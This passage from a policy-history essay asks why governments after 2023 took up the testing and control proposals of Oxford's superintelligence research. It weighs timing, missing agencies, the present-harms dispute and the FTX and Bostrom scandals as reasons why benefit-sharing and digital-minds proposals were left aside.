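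Much of what happened in 2023 fits this account. In 2020, GovAI had a core team of only nine researchers, plus 21 affiliates and collaborators. Three years later, people from that network were at the leading laboratories and helping to write the papers on testing and reporting. Dafoe became Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The network's members could explain the tests to companies and propose the rules to governments.

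### Was it a failure that governments did not adopt the rest?

Much of the Oxford work on superintelligence was not ready for governments to adopt. Bostrom and colleagues had left concrete policies to later research, so even a minister who agreed with them entirely would have had no specific policy to adopt. By Dafoe's standard, a government's failure to adopt a paper is weak evidence of the paper's value.

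This standard is almost impossible to fail. If a government acts, the network of experts gets the credit, and if it doesn't, the right moment has not come yet. A fairer test is whether the experts had a proposal ready when the moment came, and whether they raised it. They had one for testing and raised it, but they had no plan ready for a government on sharing the gains, and they barely raised the subject.

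The Windfall Clause, which Dafoe co-wrote, also shows a limit of his theory. It depended on early signatures, so an adviser who waits for the decisive moment will usually be too late to get them.

Dafoe accepted that written plans become more useful as a problem becomes urgent, giving the example of drafting the constitution of an important new institution. He also used "constitution design" to describe the problem of how a developer should control superintelligence and share its benefits. By his reasoning, someone should have been working on a draft once that problem looked close.

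Leaving distribution off the 2023 agenda therefore looks like a missed opportunity. Plans for world order depend on circumstances that nobody can yet describe, so it is too early to say the same of them. Digital minds are an intermediate case. Bostrom and Shulman's practical suggestions came out only in 2022, and nobody is known to have taken them to a government in 2023.

### Did superintelligence seem too far away?

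The obvious alternative explanation is uncertainty about timing, and there is direct evidence for it. In a 2016 White House report, President Obama's advisers concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by MIRI, a Californian research institute that studies the control problem. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) adds that they thought general AI was decades away. The report still called for policies to share AI's economic benefits broadly, mainly with automation and retraining in mind.

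Experts gave officials little reason to hurry. Dafoe's overview of the field cites a survey of machine learning researchers whose median forecast was an 8% chance of broadly human-level AI within one decade and 22% within two. By May 2023 OpenAI's leaders were talking about something more powerful arriving within ten years. Governments became much more interested in controlling AI as the expected date moved closer, as we would expect if the distant forecasts had been holding them back.

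It also predicts that the rest of the Oxford agenda would follow once politicians took superintelligence seriously, which can be tested against events since 2023. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that named superintelligence and would have required developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. In October the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. In December more than 100 British parliamentarians backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

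The word "superintelligence" had become respectable, but most of the requests were still about control. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill went slightly further by directing officials to develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The American order of June 2026 went less far. According to the Congressional Research Service, it expanded voluntary oversight of advanced models for national security but did not introduce licensing.

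Distribution did reach Congress in 2026, but Senator Sanders justified his bill by pointing to the collective knowledge behind the models, an argument that would apply even if superintelligence never arrived. Timing therefore explains fairly well when politicians became willing to talk about superintelligence, but not why they kept choosing the same part of the subject.

### Present harms, missing agencies and scandal

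In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of the AI industry objected to the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of hypothetical future dangers distracted from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. These are partly questions about who gains from AI. The dispute may therefore have made distribution one camp's issue and superintelligence the other's, though the Oxford researchers had written about both.

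Dafoe thought the conflict over present and future risks was often misplaced, since the same work can address both. Biden's order supports him to some extent, because it dealt with discrimination and privacy as well as models that might evade control. The dispute gave researchers a reason to emphasise tests that would be immediately useful. No official is known to have rejected an Oxford proposal because of the dispute.

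The lack of a suitable agency probably mattered more. British ministers had warned in the 2021 strategy that some issues could fall into gaps between regulators. Testing models suited the US Commerce and Energy Departments, which already dealt with technical standards and nuclear security. The UK government also made the subject more manageable by arguing in a paper on frontier AI that a model's risks come from its capabilities and use, whether or not it counts as general AI. No department was responsible for the welfare of software or for the world's constitution after superintelligence. But Britain created a new body to test models within months of deciding it wanted one, so the lack of an agency partly reflects a subject's low priority.

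Two scandals also hurt the reputations of people connected with this work. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in AI safety supported the movement. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s.

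The safety proposals had their best year despite these scandals, and GovAI's researchers went on advising governments, which suggests that the scandals did not make the whole field untouchable. They may still have done narrower damage if Bostrom received fewer invitations or colleagues became less willing to promote his stranger ideas, such as rights for digital minds. This damage would be hard to detect in official texts, because they had not included those ideas before the scandals either.
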